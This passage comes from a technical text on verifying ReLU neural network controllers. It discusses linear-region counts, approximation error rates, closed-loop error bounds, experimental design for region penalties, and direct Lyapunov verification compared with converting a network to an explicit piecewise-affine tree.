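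| Decay (6) | 2 × 8 | 687 | 46 s | 184 s | valid |
| Decay (6) | 1 × 20 | 7,087 | 18,602 s | 730 s | valid |

Listing the regions usually took far longer than checking them. The smaller Decay network was an exception because dReal needed about three minutes to check its nonlinear plant, which has six state variables. The listing time also grew faster than the number of regions. The larger one-layer network for Linear4d had 28 times as many regions as the smaller one, but listing them took about 1,200 times as long. Each region of the larger network has three times as many inequalities, which probably explains part of this. Halving the number of regions could therefore save much more than half the time for these networks.

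Much of the listing time may be due to the software. This verifier took 523 seconds to list 2,699 boundary regions for Linear4d, while SEEV's verifier took 11.8 seconds in total for a certificate with 3,048 boundary regions and eight state variables. The computers and certificates differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, an engineer should time several tools before setting a region limit.

None of the four plants includes a neural controller. With a ReLU controller in the loop, the formula for f changes at every boundary between the controller's regions, so the verifier has to split the certificate's boundary regions there too. For a linear plant, each resulting piece needs one linear program. Splitting a certificate's 308 boundary regions with a six-region controller gives at most 1,848 pieces. With 6,196 controller regions, the maximum is about 1.9 million, although most of these would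 probably be empty.

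## Weighing lost control performance against easier verification

An engineer deciding whether to use a controller with fewer linear regions has to find out how the smaller number of regions affects closed-loop performance, and whether a verifier could have checked the original network without converting it.

### What fewer pieces cost

Suppose a control law f depends on one state variable and has the same curvature (second derivative) M throughout an interval of length L. On a piece of length h, a straight line through the two endpoints misses f by Mh²/8 in the middle. Shifting the line by half that amount splits the error equally between the middle and the ends, which is the best an affine piece can do. With N equal pieces, h = L/N, and the largest error is

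M·L²/(16N²).

All the lines shift by the same amount, so the pieces still join up, as they must in a ReLU network. For f(x) = x²/2 between −1 and 1, the error is 0.25 with one piece and 0.0025 with ten.

With n state variables, N regions of similar size each have a width proportional to N^(−1/n). The error still grows with the square of the width, so it is proportional to N^(−2/n). More generally, Cohen and Mirebeau (2011) show in *Adaptive and anisotropic piecewise polynomial approximation* that, for smooth functions, polynomials of degree m − 1 on N pieces reach an error of order N^(−m/n). Affine pieces are the case m = 2. Fitting the pieces to the function can make the constant much smaller, but for smooth functions the exponent typically stays the same.

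No arrangement of convex regions can improve on this rate if the control law curves equally in every direction. If an affine function stays within ε of such a law on a convex region, any two states in the region are at most 4√(ε/M) apart. A small error therefore requires many small regions to cover the domain.

| State variables | Error after a hundredfold cut in pieces | Pieces needed to halve the error |
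|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 10,000 | × 1.4 |
| 2 | × 100 | × 2 |
| 4 | × 10 | × 4 |
| 6 | × 4.6 | × 8 |
| 12 | × 2.2 | × 64 |

When a controller has many state variables, extra pieces add little accuracy, so removing them loses relatively little. Error falls more slowly with the number of pieces if each piece has a constant command instead of an affine one. *Optimal approximation order of piecewise constants on convex partitions* (2019) gives the error for constant pieces as proportional to N^(−1/n), for N pieces and n state variables, when the pieces have a similar width in all directions. With four state variables, halving the error then takes 16 times as many constant pieces, compared with four times as many affine pieces.

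Real control laws rarely curve evenly. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) treats the case of one variable, in which the number of segments depends on the second derivative. For a small error ε, the number needed is about

N ≈ (1/(4√ε)) · ∫ √|f″(x)| dx,

so flat stretches need hardly any pieces. For the smoothly saturating law u = tanh(v), this gives about six pieces for an error of 0.02 and 60 for an error of 0.0002.

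A linear law with hard limits bends only at its two corners, so three pieces reproduce it exactly and a fourth would gain nothing. Using fewer than three makes the controller much less accurate. On the box of the running example, where v lies between −3 and 3, the best single affine law for the saturated command is 0.5v, which is off by 0.5 at both v = 1 and v = 3. An MPC law for a linear plant also has a finite number of pieces, and Ferlez and Shoukry's count gives an upper limit on that number.

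The rate predicts only a trend and doesn't give the smallest number of pieces for a given controller. That number is hard to find even for functions of two variables. *On the Minimum Number of Linear Pieces Required to Approximate Nonlinear Functions* (2026) presents the first algorithms for proving lower bounds on it, which settled 16 test cases, most of which need at most six pieces. Training may also place the pieces badly. The engineer therefore has to train controllers of several sizes and measure the error. If the error drops to almost zero at a small number of regions, the underlying law probably has few pieces, and a larger network would be unnecessary.

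### From command error to closed-loop error

An error in the command matters only through its effect on the state. Suppose the plant and an accurate controller together give x(t+1) = 0.9x(t), and a simplified controller adds an error e(t) that enters the loop with a factor of 0.1:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1e(t), with |e(t)| ≤ 0.02.

Each step shrinks the old deviation by 10%, and the command error adds at most 0.002. These balance at 0.002/(1 − 0.9) = 0.02, so the state ends up within 0.02 of zero. If the loop shrank deviations by only 1% per step, the same command error would allow a final deviation of 0.2. A loop that converges more slowly therefore needs a more accurate controller to meet the same bound.

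Li and You (2026) prove a similar result for linear plants under MPC in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*. They measure the distance from the target by the optimal cost V(x), which behaves roughly like the squared distance |x|². With the exact command, V falls at every step by at least a constant times |x|². A command error of up to δ can raise the next value of V by at most a constant times |x|δ plus a constant times δ². The fall outweighs the rise when |x| exceeds some multiple of δ, so the state ends up in a set whose size is proportional to δ.

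An earlier analysis used a bound on the rise that did not shrink near the target, so it guaranteed only a final set of size proportional to √δ. Under the new result, with four state variables, cutting the number of pieces a hundredfold makes both the command error and the guaranteed final set about ten times as large.

The constants in the theorem are too large to use as estimates. Li and You calculate them for a double integrator, a mass pushed by a force, with commands between −1 and 1. These constants imply a final distance of up to about 850δ, whereas the factor in the scalar example is 1. The theorem also gives a sufficient network size for a given δ, which Li and You call conservative. For the largest error the theorem allows, 0.0078, one sufficient network has about 6,500 layers and a width of about 243,000 neurons, although the exact MPC law has only 115 regions. An engineer will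 get a much better estimate for a particular controller by bounding the error in its own closed loop.

The tolerable error also depends on the state. In the scalar example, the state still converges to zero if |e| stays below |x|, so an error of 0.4 is harmless at x = 0.5 but not at x = 0.01. Li and You likewise let the error grow in proportion to the distance from the target, up to a limit. An engineer with a limited number of regions should therefore prioritize accuracy near the target, for example by weighting those states more heavily in the imitation loss. Li and You vary the accuracy by rescaling the network's input and output with functions that contain a norm and a logarithm. The resulting controller is no longer piecewise affine, so their construction does not suit exact conversion.

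Errors at a command limit need separate treatment. If the correct command is exactly 1 and the motor accepts nothing larger, any positive error violates the limit. Li and You train the network to imitate commands moved slightly inside the limits, which leaves room for error but gives up some of the actuator's range. Enforcing the limits with fixed ReLUs avoids this loss when each command has its own upper and lower limit.

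### Measures that rank controllers differently

A simplified controller can differ from the original and still control the plant better. In the running example, neuron 3 adds 0.025 to the command near the origin, so the plant comes to rest at (−0.005, −0.005) under the six-region controller. Removing neuron 3 changes the command by up to 0.07 elsewhere in the box, but the plant then comes to rest exactly at zero.

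The ranking of two controllers can also depend on the measure. One example is the unstable plant x⁺ = 1.2x − u, with commands u between −1 and 1. The reference controller is u = 1.2x, cut off at these limits. Its region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the closed loop reaches the target of zero, is |x| < 5. Beyond that, even the full command cannot stop the state from growing.

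Suppose two imitations each have three pieces. One adds 0.05 to the command before the cut-off. The other is exact except that it limits the command to ±0.9.

| Measure | Command with offset | Command limited to ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest command error for \|x\| ≤ 0.75 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Largest command error for \|x\| ≤ 5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Final state | −0.05 | 0 |
| Constraint x ≥ 0, starting from x > 0 | violated | satisfied within the region of attraction |
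| Worst cost over starts with \|x\| ≤ 4.8 | finite | unbounded |
| Region of attraction | \|x\| < 5 | \|x\| < 4.5 |

If all test episodes start within 0.75 of the target, the second imitation has the better average return and no imitation error. But from a start at x = 4.7, the state diverges under the second imitation, while the first still brings it back to the target. The average doesn't reflect this failure because no test starts there. The engineer therefore has to choose measures that fit the machine's task before comparing controllers.

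A verified region of attraction depends on the verifier as well as the controller, because the verifier may complete its proof for only part of the true region. A simpler controller can therefore have a larger verified region but a smaller true one. Simulating runs from states outside the verified region helps to tell which of the two has changed.

Controllers can also succeed in simulation but fail formal verification. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers for a cart-pole in two stages. The first shapes the controller and a Lyapunov function, and the second trains on counterexamples. After the first stage alone, every training run passed a test on sampled trajectories, but none passed formal verification. After both stages, every run passed the trajectory test and formal verification.

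### A fair comparison

To judge a region penalty, the engineer needs more than one penalized controller and one original. A reasonable set would be:

- the full-size network without a penalty
- the same network with four penalty strengths, spaced by factors of about ten
- three smaller networks trained normally, with region counts similar to those of the penalized ones
- a single affine law as a baseline.

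Training each of the eight network settings with five random seeds takes 40 runs. Verification adds at most two hours in total if each controller is limited to three minutes, and at most 40 hours if the limit is one hour. Every setting should get the same number of training steps and the same tuning effort. If the engineer tunes only the penalized networks, the comparison will favour them.

The property, the domain, the solver, the computer and the time limit must also stay the same. This is harder if a method trains a Lyapunov function together with the controller, because each run then proves stability on a different set. For the cart-pole, Li and colleagues report a verified region with an average volume of 306 and an example verification time of 76,443 seconds. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a volume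 of 1.35 and a time of 2.7 seconds. One paper treats the cart-pole in continuous time and the other in discrete time, so the difference has several causes, but the times alone would still be very misleading. The engineer should either require the same set from every controller or report the size of the set next to the time.

The results should include failed runs. When Li and colleagues ran the method of Shi and colleagues on the cart-pole with five seeds, it succeeded only once. Leaving out the other four runs would make the method look far more dependable than it was in that test. A verification that reaches the time limit should also appear on the plot, at the limit and marked as unfinished. Dropping such runs would make verification look faster than it was for the settings with the slowest controllers to verify.

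Two plots show most of the tradeoff. The first shows control performance against the number of regions. If the penalized networks perform no better than smaller networks with the same number of regions, the penalty is unnecessary. The second plot replaces the number of regions with verification time. Its results can differ from the first because a verifier may spend most of its time on the plant. It should also include the unpenalized network checked by a verifier that does not list regions, since that is the main alternative to conversion.

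The engineer can discard every controller that another one beats on both performance and verification time. The best choice among the rest is the fastest to verify that still meets the minimum performance. If the difference between two settings is smaller than the spread between seeds, the experiment has not shown that either is better. The results table should list training time separately, since a method can save an hour of verification by adding an hour of training.

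Published experiments on controllers cover only parts of this design. Tian and colleagues come closest. They report learning curves, numbers of boxes and verification times for their grid controllers, but no study seems to measure all three while varying a region penalty.

### Verification without conversion

The main objection to this approach is that an engineer can prove properties of a neural controller without listing its linear regions. If that works for a given controller and property, there is no reason to give up control performance for a smaller tree.

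Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, did this with MILPs. Their controller, Lyapunov function V and plant model are all leaky-ReLU networks, so the change in V over one step is a piecewise-affine function of the state. An MILP finds the state where V violates the required decrease the most. If the largest violation is zero, the condition holds throughout the set. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample for further training. The method produced verified controllers for a pendulum and for two- and three-dimensional quadrotors that outperformed a standard linear controller. Because the plant model is also trained, the proof applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model is accurate.

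Shi and colleagues go further and make the verifier's calculation part of training. For every state in the domain with V below a threshold, V must fall by a fixed share in the next step, and the next state must stay in the domain. The method, called CT-BaB, works as follows:

1. Divide the domain into boxes and calculate, for each one, an upper bound on how badly any state in it can violate the condition.
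2. Train the controller and V together to lower every bound that is above zero.
3. After each pass through the boxes, halve those that still have a bound above zero, which tightens the bounds.
4. Give the final boxes to the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which keeps splitting them until it has proved the condition everywhere.

An extra loss term keeps the region of attraction large, since a tiny region would satisfy the condition trivially. The table compares CT-BaB with an earlier method by Lujie Yang and colleagues (2024), which trains on individual counterexamples. This is a different group from the one that developed activation pattern alignment. Each cell gives the earlier method's result first. In the last row, the controller receives sensor readings and an estimate of the state instead of the state itself.

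| Plant (variables) | Verification time | Training and verification | Volume of region of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 33 → 1.8 s | 8.9 → 1.7 min | 239 → 505 |
| Path tracking (2) | 39 → 3.0 s | 13.1 → 3.4 min | 18.3 → 20.8 |
| 2D quadrotor (6) | 1.1 h → 49 s | 1.24 → 1.51 h | 3.29 → 54.4 |
| 2D quadrotor with sensors (8) | 8.9 → 0.8 h | 9.0 → 2.8 h | 6.7·10⁻⁹ → 1.1·10⁻⁶ |

On the six-variable quadrotor, verification was 80 times faster and the region of attraction was 16 times larger, but the total time was slightly longer because training took 1.5 hours instead of eight minutes. In the case with sensors, verification was 11 times faster, the region was 164 times larger, and the total time fell by more than two thirds. Reusing the boxes from training accounts for part of the speedup. When alpha-beta-CROWN started from the whole domain, it took 144 seconds on the six-variable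 case and did not finish within 12 hours on the case with sensors.

Training with a loss that measures the property the engineer wants to prove has an advantage over a region penalty, because the penalty measures the number of boundaries between linear regions instead.

The controllers in these tests were tiny, with eight ReLUs in each hidden layer. Shi and colleagues describe the quadrotor controller as having two layers. If one of them is the output layer, as in their description of the Lyapunov network, the controller has at most 247 linear regions before the command limits are applied. The verifier still examined about 154 million boxes, so most of the work must come from the nonlinear plant and the required decrease in V. Fewer regions would probably have saved little verification work, and an engineer could already convert a controller this small to a tree.

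Li and colleagues extended alpha-beta-CROWN to continuous time in 2025. Averaged over five seeds, their controllers' regions of attraction were several times larger than those from earlier methods on most plants with two state variables, and about 330 times larger on the cart-pole. Verification took 3 to 4 seconds for the two-variable plants, compared with 114 to 39,265 seconds with dReal. These controllers pass their commands through a hyperbolic tangent, so they cannot be converted exactly to affine laws.

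Direct verification also becomes slow as the number of state variables grows. Verifying the cart-pole, which has four, took Li and colleagues about 21 hours. For a quadrotor with six, they spent 58 hours proving only that the state never leaves a certain set. They tested convergence without proving it, by searching for counterexamples for the plants with six state variables and by simulating more than a million trajectories for a quadrotor with 12.

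### What an explicit map still offers

An explicit map still lets an engineer inspect the control law, which a single proof does not. The table of the three-neuron controller shows that the gain on x₁ is about 2 in the middle strip and nearly zero outside it, and a wrong sign would be just as easy to spot. With 6,000 affine laws, there are too many to read one by one, so the engineer would have to search the map, for example for the region with the largest gain or for neighbouring regions whose gains differ sharply.

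The tree can also be reused. A certificate trained together with a controller proves one property for one plant model. If the plant's mass or the required safety limit changes, the engineer has to repeat the proof and perhaps the training. The tree remains valid because it describes only the controller, so the engineer only has to recheck its regions.

Conversion saves time overall only if the list of regions is reused for enough properties. The earlier case had a linear plant with four state variables, 6,196 regions and one millisecond per linear program. With 20 unstable neurons, listing the regions takes up to 124 seconds, and each invariance check takes another 50. If a direct verifier needs 90 seconds per property, conversion saves time from the fourth property onwards. If the direct verifier needs less than 50 seconds, conversion is always slower. For a nonlinear plant, the checks on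 each region take longer, so the advantage may disappear.

Being able to run on simple hardware is a weaker argument for conversion. A tree computes its command with a series of comparisons and one affine law, which takes far less computation than solving an MPC problem at every step. However, *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) points out that the number of regions in an explicit MPC law can grow exponentially with the horizon and the number of constraints, so the memory needed can rule out larger applications. It proposes storing the law as a neural network instead.

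The same comparison applies to a converted ReLU controller. With four state variables and one command, a network with 20 neurons contains 121 numbers, while the 6,196 affine laws in its tree contain 30,980. The tree is hardly faster, since it needs up to 84 multiplications per command and the network needs 100. For a controller of this size, it makes more sense to verify the tree but run the network, as Chang and colleagues propose.
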